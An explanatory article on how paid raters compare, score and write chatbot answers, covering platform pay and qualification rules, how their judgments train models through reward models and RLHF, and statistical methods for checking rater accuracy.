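# How people are paid to grade and write AI answers, and how their work trains chatbots

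## What paid raters do and who pays them

AI laboratories pay people to compare, score, correct and write chatbot answers, and they train their chatbots on the results. These people are called raters, though companies also call them annotators, labellers, AI trainers and experts. Raters usually work through a platform, a company that recruits and tests them, assigns their tasks and pays them on behalf of a laboratory.

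Paid labelling is older than chatbots. In 2007 the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li turned to Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. More than 49,000 workers there labelled the 3.2 million images behind ImageNet, a dataset for teaching computers to recognise objects. Most of those labels were matters of fact, such as whether a photograph contains a horse. Two careful people can disagree, however, about whether one answer to a legal question is better than another.

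AI labs keep paying for these judgments long after a chatbot is released. The journalist Cox (2026) reported in *Inside ‘Project Lily’* that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and rate and critique the replies. Anthropic confirmed to Cox that it also uses human review.

### One prompt from start to finish

In an invented example, a tenant tells a chatbot that the landlord is keeping the deposit because of a few nail holes in the wall, and asks whether this is allowed. The chatbot produces two answers. Answer A is four lines long and says that no landlord may charge for nail holes. Answer B is longer. It says that many places treat small holes as ordinary wear but that the lease and local law decide the matter, and it advises the tenant to ask for an itemised list of deductions.

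Prompts can come from raters or from the public. Mindrift (2025), the recruiting platform of the data company Toloka, describes a project in which professionals from medicine, linguistics and other fields wrote multi-step dialogues based on their daily work, then identified what the model did well and badly. OpenAI's contractors work on prompts from the public. According to Cox, they do not see usernames, and OpenAI tries to remove personal information first, but the company acknowledged that sensitive details can still get through.

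Before seeing the tenant's question, the rater may have to qualify with a test result, a credential or a record of earlier work. The rater then reads the guidelines and both answers, picks B, and writes a sentence or two explaining why. The rater might write that A presents a rule as universal when it varies from place to place, while B gives the tenant something to do next.

The comparison now goes to a reviewer, a rater paid to check other raters' work, who can approve it or send it back. Reviewers often send work back. One Mindrift trainer, whose first few tasks took days, described finally having a task pass on the first attempt as "cause for celebration". Tasks that the reviewer or the customer approves are called accepted work, and a rater's approval rate is the share of their submissions that are accepted. A platform can use that record to decide which tasks the rater sees next or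 to set the rater's pay tier, a level of pay tied to results, credentials, language or country.

Platforms have other checks besides the reviewer. They can mix in gold questions, which have known answers but look like any other task. They can also give the same pair of answers to several raters and measure agreement, meaning how often the raters make the same judgment, sometimes correcting for matches expected by chance. Neither check perfectly suits the question about nail holes. It has no single correct answer, so it would not work well as a gold question, and five raters without legal training might all agree on the confident answer A.

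Finally, the platform sends the laboratory the prompt, the two answers, and the rater's choice and explanation. The laboratory trains the chatbot on this comparison together with thousands of others, and any single one changes the chatbot very little.

### Comparisons, scores, demonstrations and rubrics

The comparison is one of four main things a laboratory buys from raters. All four can start from the same question about the deposit.

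| Product | What the rater hands over | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | A judgment that one answer to a prompt is better than another | B is better than A, because A ignores local law |
| Score | A mark for a single answer on a fixed scale | Answer A: accuracy 2 out of 5, clarity 5 out of 5 |
| Demonstration | An answer, written or corrected by the rater, for the model to imitate | "Often not, for a few small holes, but check your lease and local law. Ask for an itemised list of deductions." |
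| Rubric | A list of criteria, often with weights, for scoring any answer to the prompt | Depends on lease and local law: +4. Ask for itemised list: +3. Plain language: +1. States a local rule as universal: −5 |

Comparing two answers is quick, and the rater does not have to decide what a 4 out of 5 means. But a comparison does not show whether the better answer is any good. Scores do show this if different raters use the scale in the same way, which they may not. Writing a demonstration is harder than comparing answers because the rater has to know the right answer and write it well, rather than only recognise it.

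A rater who writes a rubric decides in advance what a good answer must contain, and someone else, or another AI model, applies the list. This is the only one of the tasks in which the rater judges no answer. With the rubric in the table, answer B earns 8 points and answer A ends at minus 4. The same list can score answers the chatbot has not yet written, so the quality of the rubric affects those scores too.

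### How feedback becomes training

A laboratory starts with a model that has learned to continue text by training on a very large body of writing. Such a model may have learned plenty about deposits and still respond to the tenant with more questions, since that is also a plausible continuation. Supervised fine-tuning addresses this by training the model to reproduce demonstrations. The laboratory gives the model the tenant's question and adjusts the model to make the rater's answer a more likely continuation. Over many demonstrations, the model learns patterns that carry over to other questions, such as answering directly and mentioning when local law matters.

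A chatbot can't learn from a comparison such as "B is better than A" by copying it, so the laboratory uses comparisons to train a second model, called the reward model. This model takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a numerical score. Training adjusts it until the answers raters preferred score higher than the ones they rejected. The reward model can then score answers that no rater has read, predicting how raters would judge them.

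In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the chatbot writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the laboratory adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. A limited number of human judgments can therefore shape answers to an unlimited number of prompts, but raters' mistakes can spread in the same way. If raters regularly prefer a confident answer to a correct one, the reward model will score confidence highly and RLHF will make the chatbot more confident, although nobody at the laboratory asked for that. Rubrics can replace the reward model, in which case a model checks each criterion and the total serves as the score.

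### Who sets the guidelines, the pay and the acceptance rules

The laboratory and the platform both make decisions about raters' work, and which company decides what can vary. Under a managed service, the laboratory typically specifies the data it wants, and the platform finds the raters, sets their pay, runs the reviews and sells the finished data. Either company may provide the guidelines. The laboratory can still reject the data it receives, so a rater's work may have to meet both companies' standards.

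On self-service platforms, customers make most of these decisions. According to *Prolific*, a profile by the investment-research firm Sacra, customers of the London platform Prolific choose who may take part, using more than 300 filters, as well as how many people they need and how much each person earns. Corporate customers pay Prolific a fee of 42.8% on top of participants' pay, so about $70 of every $100 they spend reaches the participants. Sacra describes approval and payment as automatic once a participant returns from the customer's task. Customers can run tasks on their own software, while Prolific handles the identity and behaviour checks itself.

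A single platform can offer both arrangements. In 2025 Mindrift added self-service projects, in which the client's guidelines contain the project rules, payment details and quality requirements, while Mindrift handles quality control and support. A rater who wants to dispute a low rate or a rejected task therefore has to know which kind of project it was. Raters are usually independent contractors, so they have no employment contract to rely on in a dispute. Some have challenged that status in court.

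Laboratories hire some raters themselves instead of going through platforms. Sacra's *Jemma White, COO of Prolific, on why humans ensure AI safety* reports that every leading laboratory has built an internal pool of raters or bought a stake in a supplier. They still use outside suppliers to validate data, get second opinions and reach groups of people missing from their own pools. White forecasts that regulation will increase the need for this service, but her company sells it, so the forecast deserves some caution. It is easy to believe that laboratories still need outside raters, because a laboratory that needs forty Portuguese-speaking nurses for three weeks has little reason to employ them permanently.

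### The main platforms

The platforms' published sizes can't be compared directly, because some platforms count everyone who has joined and others count only active people. Almost none publish the number of people rating chatbot answers in a given week.

Scale AI, founded in San Francisco in 2016, runs Outlier, where raters evaluate and write text for language models, and Remotasks, which focuses on images and self-driving cars. Meta has owned 49% of Scale, without voting rights, since June 2025. Sacra puts Scale's workforce at more than 100,000 contractors and notes that the deal made customers worry about the independence of their data. Their worry is understandable, because Meta trains chatbots that compete with theirs.

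Surge AI recruits through a subsidiary, DataAnnotation. Edwin Chen founded Surge in 2020 and still held about 75% of it in September 2025. The company had around 110 employees that year, and by then it had contracted with more than a million raters.

Mercor was founded in 2023 and specialises in professionals such as lawyers, doctors, engineers and bankers. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, its chief executive, Foody (2026), announced that investors including Nvidia and Salesforce had put in $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion. Foody also wrote of "more than five million experts in our network" who get paid to train models. Only a year earlier Mercor said it managed 30,000 contractors, so five million is more likely the number of people who have signed up than the number working.

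Prolific began in 2014 as a way for academics to find participants for their studies, and it has stayed independent, raising little more than $33 million in outside funding. Its website lists over 200,000 active participants and over 35,000 users who collect data from them. Participants gave more than 8 million hours in 2025, or roughly 40 hours each, according to Sinha (2025), but that total includes short surveys on subjects like breakfast. Prolific has far fewer specialists in AI annotation, 11,000 according to Sacra. It also uses comparisons to test models already on the market. For HUMAINE, its public ranking of 29 models, nearly 27,000 people made over 100,000 comparisons, and preferences varied between demographic groups.

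Toloka, based in Amsterdam, has the most complicated ownership. In May 2025 its parent, the AI infrastructure company Nebius, brought in Jeff Bezos's investment firm, Bezos Expeditions, as Toloka's lead investor. Verdict, a business news site, reported that Nebius would keep a majority of the economic interest but give up majority voting control. Nebius therefore stopped including Toloka's results in its own (Nebius, 2025), and its accounts for the first quarter of 2026 still reported Toloka as an investment rather than a subsidiary (Nebius, 2026). Mindrift had more than 20,000 trainers in 2025, 70% of them with advanced degrees. They completed 670,100 tasks that year, about 33 each, which suggests that for many of them this was occasional work.

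### Paid judgments and the thumbs-up button

Ordinary users also give feedback when they click the thumbs-up or thumbs-down under a reply, and laboratories can train chatbots on those clicks. These users are unpaid, and nobody tests them, gives them guidelines or reviews their ratings. The tenant in the example might well give answer A a thumbs-up because it gives the news the tenant hoped for. Cox's reporting shows that one conversation can involve both an unpaid user and a paid rater, with the user writing the prompt for free and a contractor later being paid to judge the reply.

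A paid rater has no deposit at stake, has read the guidelines and may hold a law degree. But raters also want their work accepted, and they want to finish quickly enough to keep their hourly earnings up. Platforms try to manage these interests with tests, approval rates and higher pay for people with a track record or a credential. Laboratories pay for the resulting judgments on the assumption that they improve chatbots. That assumption has two parts that need separate evidence: that paying more for proven skill produces better judgments, and that better judgments produce better chatbots.

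## What platform rules and job listings show about qualifying and pay

Platforms' public rules and job listings show how raters qualify and what hourly rates the platforms advertise. They are partial evidence of whether platforms pay more for proven skill, which is useful to know before asking whether that higher pay produces better judgments. Workers' surveys and court cases are better evidence of what raters earn once their unpaid time is counted.

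### Accepted work on Mechanical Turk

Amazon opened Mechanical Turk in late 2005 and called the customers who posted tasks there requesters. The site once had more than 500,000 registered workers. Kauffman (2026), in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here*, describes the work as surveys, data collection, content moderation and AI training, most of it badly paid. Kauffman started working on the site after an illness in 2015 made it necessary to work from home, and relied on it as a full-time job.

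On Amazon Mechanical Turk, a worker accepted a task, completed it before a timer ran out and submitted it. According to the site's *FAQs*, the requester then had up to 30 days to approve or reject it, and workers were paid only for approved work. Requesters also set a delay after which the site approved the work automatically, and Amazon advised them to keep this delay short. A worker who got stuck could return a task without affecting their rating, so returning it was safer than submitting a doubtful answer.

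Amazon gave inconsistent grounds for rejecting work. Its contract, Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Participation Agreement*, required "good cause". In the FAQs, Amazon told workers that a requester might reject an answer for being wrong or for not following the instructions. But in Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Approving and rejecting work*, it advised requesters to reject only work that clearly showed no effort, and called it inappropriate to penalise workers for honest misreadings or for the requester's badly written instructions.

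The difference matters most for tasks that call for judgment. Suppose a requester had asked which answer to the tenant's question about nail holes was better, and a careful worker chose B while the requester preferred A. A requester who followed Amazon's advice would have paid the worker, but under the FAQs the requester could have called the choice wrong and paid nothing. Amazon did not settle such disputes, so the worker could only write to the requester, who might not reply. The requester could reverse the rejection, but only within 30 days after the worker submitted the work.

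The agreement also gave the requester ownership of the work as soon as the worker finished it, even if the requester never approved it. A requester could therefore reject a thousand labels and keep them without paying. Rejecting work without good cause broke the contract, but Amazon left it to the worker to object.

Rejections also did lasting damage by lowering a worker's approval rate. Amazon made an exception for beginners, according to Amazon Mechanical Turk's *QualificationRequirement*, a technical reference for requesters. Anyone who had submitted fewer than 100 tasks had a rate of 100%, no matter how many tasks requesters had rejected. A worker with ten rejections among the first 99 tasks would therefore drop from 100% to about 90% after submitting the hundredth.

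Requesters could refuse workers whose approval rate was below a minimum. Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Selecting eligible workers* uses 95% as an example. A worker with 14 rejections in 200 submissions has a rate of 93%, and would need another 80 tasks without a rejection to reach 95%. Newcomers showed a rate of 100%, so Amazon suggested that requesters who wanted to exclude them also require more than 100 approved tasks. Requesters could also add their own test, with an answer key, and hide a task from anyone who did not qualify.

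Amazon's guides define the approval rate in conflicting ways. *Selecting eligible workers* defines it as the share of a worker's tasks that one particular requester had approved, while the technical reference counts everything the worker had submitted to any requester. The broader definition fits better with Amazon's remark that most workers "zealously guard" their rating and avoid requesters they consider unfair. If each requester had kept a separate rate, an unfair one could have done little to hurt a worker's chances with others.

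Requesters set the payment for each task, so a worker with 5,000 approvals and a worker with 50 earned the same for the same task, bonuses aside. A good record could raise a worker's pay only indirectly, by letting them see and accept more tasks, including any better-paid ones that requesters had closed to other people.

Masters, the highest status on the site, also gave access to restricted tasks. Amazon granted it automatically, using statistical models of each worker's approval rate, time on the site and variety of work. Workers could not apply for it, and Amazon could revoke it if their performance declined. Requesters paid an extra 5% to restrict a task to Masters, but that fee went to Amazon. CloudResearch, which helps researchers find participants, warned in *Selecting Worker Requirements* that most workers were not Masters and that requiring the status would slow a study down. The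 company knew of no evidence that Masters were worth the fee for basic surveys. Testing whether approval rates predict good work would require experiments.

Amazon stopped taking new Mechanical Turk customers on July 30, 2026 and closed the marketplace on September 30. It gave almost no explanation. The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (2026) quotes the homepage banner: "Following an assessment, we've made the decision to close AWS Mechanical Turk". TechSpot's *Amazon is shutting down Mechanical Turk after more than 20 years* (2026) points to competition from Scale AI, Mercor and Prolific. That explanation is plausible, but Amazon has not confirmed it.

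Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Closure FAQs* (2026) gave requesters another month, until October 30, to approve or reject finished work or add a bonus. The site then approved whatever was left. Workers had until November 30 to check their payment settings. Their approval rates came from Amazon's own marketplace data and became useless when the marketplace closed. People who had protected a rating for years now have to qualify again on platforms that run their own tests.

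### Getting onto a platform today

DataAnnotation, Outlier and Mercor all tell applicants how to qualify. They do much more of their screening before a worker's first task than Mechanical Turk does, and rely less on the record the worker builds up afterwards.

Applying is quick. On DataAnnotation, applicants choose a track, such as general work, coding or law, and go straight to a test. The company asks generalists for a bachelor's degree or equivalent experience. Outlier applicants enter their education and work history and select their areas of expertise. According to Outlier's *In Collaboration with Scale AI*, the platform prefers graduate students and people with a master's or doctorate but encourages others to apply. Mercor works more like a job board. The company says applicants pick a listing, upload a résumé and complete a checklist that varies by role.

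DataAnnotation's Starter Assessment takes about an hour, or up to two for specialised subjects such as chemistry or law, according to the company's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Each applicant gets one attempt, and those who pass hear within a few days. The company says it has too many applicants to answer each one, so those who hear nothing may have failed or may still be under review. It does not state whether it pays applicants for their time. Outlier's general onboarding, which includes skill screenings and an identity check, takes 30 to 90 minutes according to its *Frequently asked questions*. Each project then has its own onboarding.

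**The AI interview.** DataAnnotation advertises that it holds no interviews. Mercor uses software to interview applicants, according to its *AI Interview*. The program asks questions about the role for roughly 20 minutes, with the applicant's camera and microphone on, then produces a transcript and evaluates the answers. Applicants can practise as often as they like. They can retake the real interview up to three times, but only the latest attempt counts, and hiring managers can see the number of retakes. Mercor gives no individual feedback. It calls the interview its "only method for screening candidates", but it also uses written tests and trial work, so the phrase must mean that no human conducts interviews. micro1, another platform that recruits experts, also has an AI interviewer, called Zara.

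**Trial work.** Mercor may ask an applicant to complete a four-to-six-hour sample of work that resembles the real project. Under the rules in its *Work Trials*, Mercor pays the applicant whether or not it makes an offer, but it can withhold payment if the work is incomplete or careless. It pays each person for only one trial, even if they are given several. Mercor also pays people who take its rubric-writing course during a trial or a contract, but not those who are still applying. Of all the entry steps, the trial comes closest to testing what a rater will actually do, because someone can do well in a 20-minute interview and still write poor rubrics.

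**Identity checks.** Platforms check raters' identities to make sure that the person who passed the test is the one doing the work. Outlier accepts passports, driving licences and similar documents during onboarding. Mercor checks identity only after it has made an offer. According to Mercor's *Project Onboarding*, the rater signs a contract and a confidentiality agreement, waits about five working days for a background check, and uploads an identity document with a short selfie video. Raters usually have to repeat the identity check for every new offer. Alignerr, a competing platform, says that raters paid through the payment company Stripe can connect only a bank account from the country on their identity document.

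Qualifying does not guarantee work. Outlier warns that it occasionally has more qualified people than tasks and that some newcomers don't get a project right after onboarding. Mercor pays its workers weekly for the hours they record with Insightful, a time-tracking program. Mercor's *All Work Paid* promises to pay for legitimate recorded time by default. Mercor can withhold pay for fraud, bad-faith submissions and time logged without working, but only after a person examines the screenshots and activity records. Under these rules, a rater is paid for an hour of honest work even if it is rejected, which would have earned nothing on Mechanical Turk, although a rater with too many such hours may lose the contract.

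**Further qualifications.** Raters can qualify for more work by taking more tests. On DataAnnotation, passing extra specialist assessments leads to higher-paying projects. An Outlier engineer told applicants that contributors see only projects that match their verified skills, and Outlier reports that people who have passed its screenings get a much steadier supply of work. Mercor counts a passed assessment towards similar roles. Its Instant Offers scheme shows hiring managers the people whose interviews, assessments and availability already fit a listing. Colleagues on Mercor can also endorse each other's work, though Mercor has not published any pay rise for endorsements.

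**Becoming a reviewer**, which means checking other people's work, is the hardest step to find out about. Mercor's public index of guides and policies has no entry on it, and DataAnnotation's answers to applicants don't cover it. Raters can't learn from either source what record they need or how much more the role pays, if anything.

**Removal.** Mercor's *Project Offboarding* distinguishes the end of a project, which does not affect a rater's standing, from removal for misconduct or poor performance. Misconduct includes falsifying work, misusing AI and sharing confidential material, and a rater who commits it can lose pay as well as the project. For poor performance, meaning missed deadlines or work that needs repeated revision, the project lead may first set a trial period with specific expectations. DataAnnotation says projects can disappear from a rater's dashboard because demand has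 fallen or because the rater's work was not good enough, but a rater whose dashboard is empty cannot tell which reason applies.

Other platforms differ on whether a removed rater can come back. According to iMerit's *Project Release and Termination*, losing one project does not necessarily rule out others. Turing's *Project Offboarding* (2026) makes removal from a particular project permanent.

### Advertised pay in December 2026

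The broadest collection of current rates is *The AI Training Rate Card*, from AITraining.jobs, a job site that checks the platforms' public listings every hour. On December 4, 2026, it counted 3,988 open roles with a stated hourly rate and calculated each platform's median rate from the previous four weeks of listings. The site earns commissions for referring people to platforms, so it benefits when the work looks attractive. Its figures are also advertised rates, which can be far from what raters earn, since someone offered $300 an hour may get only two hours of work a month.

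Pay differed most between platforms in law, medicine and finance. For those roles open to US residents, median advertised hourly pay ranged from $24 at Volga Partners to $300 at Surge AI. In the typical kind of work open to US residents, the best-paying platform advertised 4.35 times as much as the worst-paying one.

The gaps remain large within a single profession:

| Field or language | Highest platform median | Lowest platform median |
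|---|---|---|
| Medicine and nursing | $180 (Handshake AI) | $37 (Invisible) |
| Law | $141 (IXO) | $20 (RWS TrainAI Community) |
| Finance and accounting | $180 (Surge AI) | $18 (Volga Partners) |
| Software and IT | $110 (IXO) | $30 (Rise Data Labs) |
| Work in English | $160 (Alignerr) | $12 (OpenTrain AI) |

Mathematics and science roles open to US residents had an overall median of $90, which was also micro1's figure. AfterQuery advertised $114 for this work and Invisible $37. The overall median was also $90 for red-teaming, which means trying to provoke a model into harmful or mistaken answers so that the laboratory can fix them. Platform medians for red-teaming ranged from $50 at Mercor to $150 at AfterQuery. AfterQuery also had the highest median for work in several languages and for translation.

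Few platforms publish a full set of rates of their own. DataAnnotation does, by track:

| DataAnnotation track | Advertised starting pay per hour | What the rater needs |
|---|---|---|
| General | $20 or more | Bachelor's degree or equivalent experience |
| Multilingual | $20 or more | Native fluency in another language as well as English |
| Coding | $40 or more | Programming experience |
| Science and mathematics | $40 or more | Master's or doctorate, or a bachelor's degree with at least ten years' experience |
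| Law, finance and medicine | $50 or more | A professional licence or similar credential |

Even these figures may be out of date. On its homepage, DataAnnotation offers generalists $25 to $30 or more and experts $50 to $100 or more. The homepage is probably newer than the list of tracks, because it puts total payments to contributors above $150 million, while the list appears beside a total of just over $20 million.

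Surge AI's median pay for law, medicine and finance is $300, six times the $50 starting rate for licensed professionals at its subsidiary, DataAnnotation. A doctor could work for the same group of companies at either rate. The listings do not show how different the tasks are.

### Why some offers are higher

A platform might offer a rater more because they have done good work there, hold an outside credential, have a skill that few applicants have, or live in a country where wages are high. Often several of these reasons apply to the same person, such as a cardiologist in Boston who has passed a difficult test, so it's impossible to tell from one advertised rate how much each contributes.

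Outside credentials have the clearest effect on pay. On DataAnnotation's published scale, a licensed lawyer starts at two and a half times the generalist's rate. Lawyers must also pass an assessment, and someone who could pass it but has no licence doesn't meet the stated requirements. Coding work is more open, since the listing asks for programming experience but no particular degree.

Pay also depends heavily on location. When AITraining.jobs includes roles in every country, the lowest platform median in law, medicine and finance falls from $24 to $12, at Welo Data. AITraining.jobs attributes part of the gap between Welo Data and Surge to the countries where they hire. US jobs can also pay little. TELUS Digital's *Content Reviewer*, a 2025 US listing for a job that needed no professional experience, gave estimated earnings of $14 an hour. A similar US listing, TELUS International's *Content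 Reviewer*, required three years' residence in the country, a language assessment and an open-book exam. TELUS tested applicants for this kind of work, as other platforms do, but its pay was still far below $90.

Scarcity is harder to see, because a listing does not show how many qualified people applied. It probably explains some of the gap between $37 and $180 for medicine and nursing, since a project that needs a paediatric surgeon this week has fewer people to choose from than one that any nurse can do. But the category is so broad that the two platforms may be recruiting for different jobs. DataAnnotation treats a second language as a special skill, with its own track and assessment, but starts pay at the same $20 as for general work, apparently because enough applicants speak the languages it needs most. Rare languages may well pay more, but this would not show in a single starting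 rate for the whole track.

The remaining factor is skill that a rater has proved on the platform, which the case for paying by track record depends on. DataAnnotation promises that every track offers "higher rates based on strong performance", but it gives no amounts, no threshold and no figure for how many people get a rise. The most specific example comes from its blog post about alternatives to its own platform, where it reports that a competitor, Stellar AI, pays $28 an hour at first and $40 once a rater has completed every stage of qualification. That would be a 43% rise for passing tests in English, logic and basic programming. The report is second-hand, and the rise it describes rewards test results rather than a record of accepted work.

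Elsewhere, platforms usually reward good work with more work, according to their public rules. A high approval rate opened restricted tasks on Mechanical Turk, passing Outlier's screenings brings a steadier supply of tasks, and good earlier results on Mercor can lead to a quicker offer. More hours at the same rate mean higher earnings, so raters have a reason to be careful. The rules also show that raters with credentials get higher offers. The evidence that hourly pay rises with demonstrated skill is much weaker, consisting of a promise without numbers and one second-hand example.

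### Prizes for accepted questions

Humanity's Last Exam paid contributors exact amounts based on the quality of their questions. It is a benchmark, a set of very difficult questions for testing AI models, made by Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit organisation. The questions were meant to measure models rather than train them, but writing them was much the same work as an expert does on a platform when writing a hard prompt with a reference answer.

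*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan and colleagues, 2025) describes how an exam for AI models was put together. In late 2024 the organisers invited experts around the world to submit questions and offered $500,000 in prizes. Contributors submitted each question with its answer and an explanation. Software then tested the question on several leading models, and only questions the models failed went to reviewers with graduate degrees, who scored them and suggested improvements. The organisers made the final selection. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that the models failed, and the finished exam has 2,500.

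The 50 best questions each won $5,000, and the next 500 each won $500. Writers of other accepted questions could become co-authors on the paper but received no money. At most 22% of the questions in the final exam therefore earned a cash prize, and a writer whose question failed at any stage was paid nothing for it. Under Mercor's rules, by contrast, someone who works honestly on a trial for six hours earns the agreed rate even if Mercor then turns them down.

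The prizes depended on the question rather than the writer's degree, so they rewarded demonstrated skill more directly than an hourly pay tier for lawyers or doctors does. A contest like this would suit someone who depends on the income much less than someone who has a salary and can use co-authorship to build a reputation.

The scheme's first filter could also let through questions with wrong official answers, because models fail these as well as difficult ones when their correct replies are marked as mistakes. Reviewers were responsible for catching such questions, but they missed some. FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI for science, examined the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions in 2025 and reported that about 29% had answers that conflicted with published research. Some of those conflicts may reflect real disagreement among scientists, but a writer could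 still get a question accepted, and possibly win a prize for it, with an answer that other experts in the field would reject.

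## What theory says about measuring skill and paying for honest effort

Errors in an answer key can cause good raters to fail and bad ones to pass, but even with a perfect key, the results depend a lot on chance. A platform has to judge raters' skill and effort from their answers alone, then set pay that makes effort worthwhile for them. Statisticians and economists have worked on both problems for decades. Their models assume simplified raters who respond predictably to money, so they show what a pay scheme could achieve, but experiments are needed to find out whether it does.

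### What gold questions can detect

Suppose a platform mixes ten gold questions into a rater's work and requires nine correct answers. A rater who is right 90% of the time has about a 35% chance of getting all ten right and about a 39% chance of getting exactly nine, and so passes about 74% of the time. A rater who is right 70% of the time passes about 15% of the time, and someone who flips a coin between two answers passes about 1% of the time.

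The test is therefore very good at screening out raters who guess at random, but only fair at separating good raters from mediocre ones, and a quarter of good raters fail it. With 20 questions and a pass mark of 17, the good rater passes 87% of the time and the mediocre one 11%, but the platform pays for twice as many answers it already has.

How well a pass identifies good raters also depends on who applies. If half the applicants are right 90% of the time and half are right 70% of the time, about 83% of those who pass the ten-question test are the better raters. If only one applicant in ten is that good, the figure falls to 35%.

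All of this assumes that raters treat gold questions like any others. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* that a gold question for comparisons must have a nearly certain answer and look like the rest of the work. They recommend using between a few tens and a hundred gold questions, since raters can learn to spot a small set. To find suitable pairs of answers, they select those on which an existing reward model has the highest confidence. On most of the six datasets, the model's choice matched the recorded preference for more than 90% of the pairs in the top tenth by confidence.

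The drawback of choosing questions this way is that a laboratory least needs human help with the pairs a reward model is surest about. A rater could do well on all of those pairs and still be poor at judging close calls.

Liu, Cai and colleagues tested their questions on 90 Prolific participants, who each chose the safer answer in nine pairs. Two pairs were gold questions, and anyone who got both right earned a bonus worth half the base payment. For 45 people, the gold pairs looked like all the others. Those who got both right were 92.2% accurate on the remaining seven pairs, compared with 81.1% for those who missed at least one. The other 45 saw the same gold pairs with an added instruction to pick a particular answer, a common attention check in surveys. The gap in this group was smaller, at 90.3% compared with 83.3%. The groups were small, and each person answered only seven of these remaining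 questions. Everyone was offered the bonus, so the comparison can't show whether it made anyone more careful.

### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

Gold questions require somebody to know the answers in advance. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, offered a method that doesn't need known answers. A patient's medical record can contain errors, and nobody has the patient's "true" answers to check it against, so they estimated the true answers and each observer's error rates together.

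The Dawid–Skene model assumes that every question has one true answer. It represents each rater with a confusion matrix, a table of how likely they are to give each possible answer when a particular answer is true. The matrix can describe a generous rater as well as a careless one. If someone reliably gives 4 out of 5 to work that deserves a 3, the method can learn to treat their 4 as a 3.

That flexibility requires data, because with five possible scores, each rater's matrix contains 20 separate numbers to estimate. *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing* (2014) warns that the full model often overfits small datasets, meaning that it fits chance patterns as if they were real. A simpler version, which *A Technical Survey on Statistical Modelling and Design Methods for Crowdsourcing* (2018) calls the one-coin model, gives each rater a single accuracy.

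In a made-up example, three raters compare pairs of answers. Ruth is right 90% of the time, and Omar and Lena are each right 60% of the time. On one pair, Ruth prefers B while Omar and Lena prefer A, so a majority vote picks A. But the chance of these votes is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 14.4%, if B is better, and 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 3.6%, if A is better. If A and B were equally likely to be better beforehand, B now has an 80% chance of being better, because Ruth's vote outweighs the other two combined.

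A platform does not know these accuracies at the start, so the method estimates them by repeating two steps until the numbers stop changing. First, it uses its current estimate of each rater's accuracy to calculate how likely each answer is to be right. Then it uses those probabilities to update its estimate of each rater's accuracy. The labelling company Toloka supplies software for this, and its documentation page *crowdkit.aggregation.classification.dawid skene.DawidSkene* describes the same two steps.

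Suppose Ruth, Omar and Lena have judged 100 pairs:

| Votes | Pairs |
|---|---|
| All three agree | 34 |
| Ruth disagrees with the other two | 18 |
| Omar disagrees with the other two | 24 |
| Lena disagrees with the other two | 24 |

The procedure commonly starts by treating the majority as correct, which gives Ruth an accuracy of 82% and Omar and Lena 76% each. At those accuracies, Ruth has only a 31% chance of being right when she disagrees with both of them. Dawid and Skene called the procedure "slow but sure", and repeating its steps lowers Omar's and Lena's estimates faster than Ruth's. On the sixth round, her chance of being right against both passes 50%. The estimates eventually settle at 90% for Ruth and 60% each for Omar and Lena.

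The method estimates each rater's accuracy from how often the raters agree with one another. Out of 100 pairs, Ruth agrees with Omar on 58 and with Lena on 58, but Omar and Lena agree with each other on only 52, close to the 50 expected from coin flips. This pattern suggests that Ruth is usually right and the others are right less often. The method has to assume that raters do better than chance, because the same votes would fit equally well if Ruth were right only 10% of the time and the others 40%. I chose these counts to match the true accuracies exactly. With 100 real pairs, luck could easily hide a difference between 52 and 58.

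### When raters share a mistake

The arithmetic for Ruth, Omar and Lena depends on their errors being unrelated. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) describes this as the key assumption of the Dawid–Skene model, in which one rater's response gives no further information about another's once the true answer is known. Real raters' errors can be related because they read the same guidelines and often share the same false beliefs.

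Suppose four raters without legal training all choose the confident answer about nail holes, and a lawyer chooses the cautious one. Over many such questions, the method will score the four as reliable and the lawyer as unreliable. A platform that used those scores to assign better work would then penalise the only rater who was right.

The best measurements of shared mistakes come from AI models used as judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models decide whether one sentence follows from another and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. A panel of k judges is worth roughly k / (1 + (k − 1) × r) independent votes, where r is the average correlation between their errors. The correlation here was 0.39, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 votes. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their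 errors had been independent.

Dawid–Skene didn't solve the problem. On one dataset it was right 70.7% of the time, compared with 72.0% for a plain majority vote. It did slightly better than majority voting on another dataset, and equally well when the models had to choose the better of two chatbot answers. For people, Kohli roughly estimates that ten labels are worth four to six independent ones. That estimate treats raters as interchangeable, so it can't be used to identify a group who share a particular misconception.

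*Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) gives an example with three judges, two of whom nearly always vote the same way, so a split between them is informative. For one set of votes, a calculation that assumes independence gives a label a 97% chance of being correct, when its true chance is 4%. The calculation already uses the correct accuracy for every judge, so better gold questions would not help. The example is deliberately extreme, but the paper also proves that under some kinds of dependence the error remains however many judges are added.

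Newer methods try to model the dependence directly. When judges agree, *JABER* (2026) considers two explanations, that the label is correct or that the judges share a bias, and updates both as more judgments arrive. Such a method still needs some judgments from outside the group, because if every available judge has the same misconception, their votes alone can't reveal it.

### When there is no single right answer

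Some comparisons have no true answer for Dawid–Skene to estimate, because one careful rater may want a short reply and another a thorough one. Checking raters against an expert is very inefficient for these comparisons. Suppose 60% of careful people would prefer reply B. A careful rater and a careful expert will agree only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52), while a rater who flips a coin will agree with the expert 50% of the time. Telling the careful rater from the one flipping a coin would take thousands of checks.

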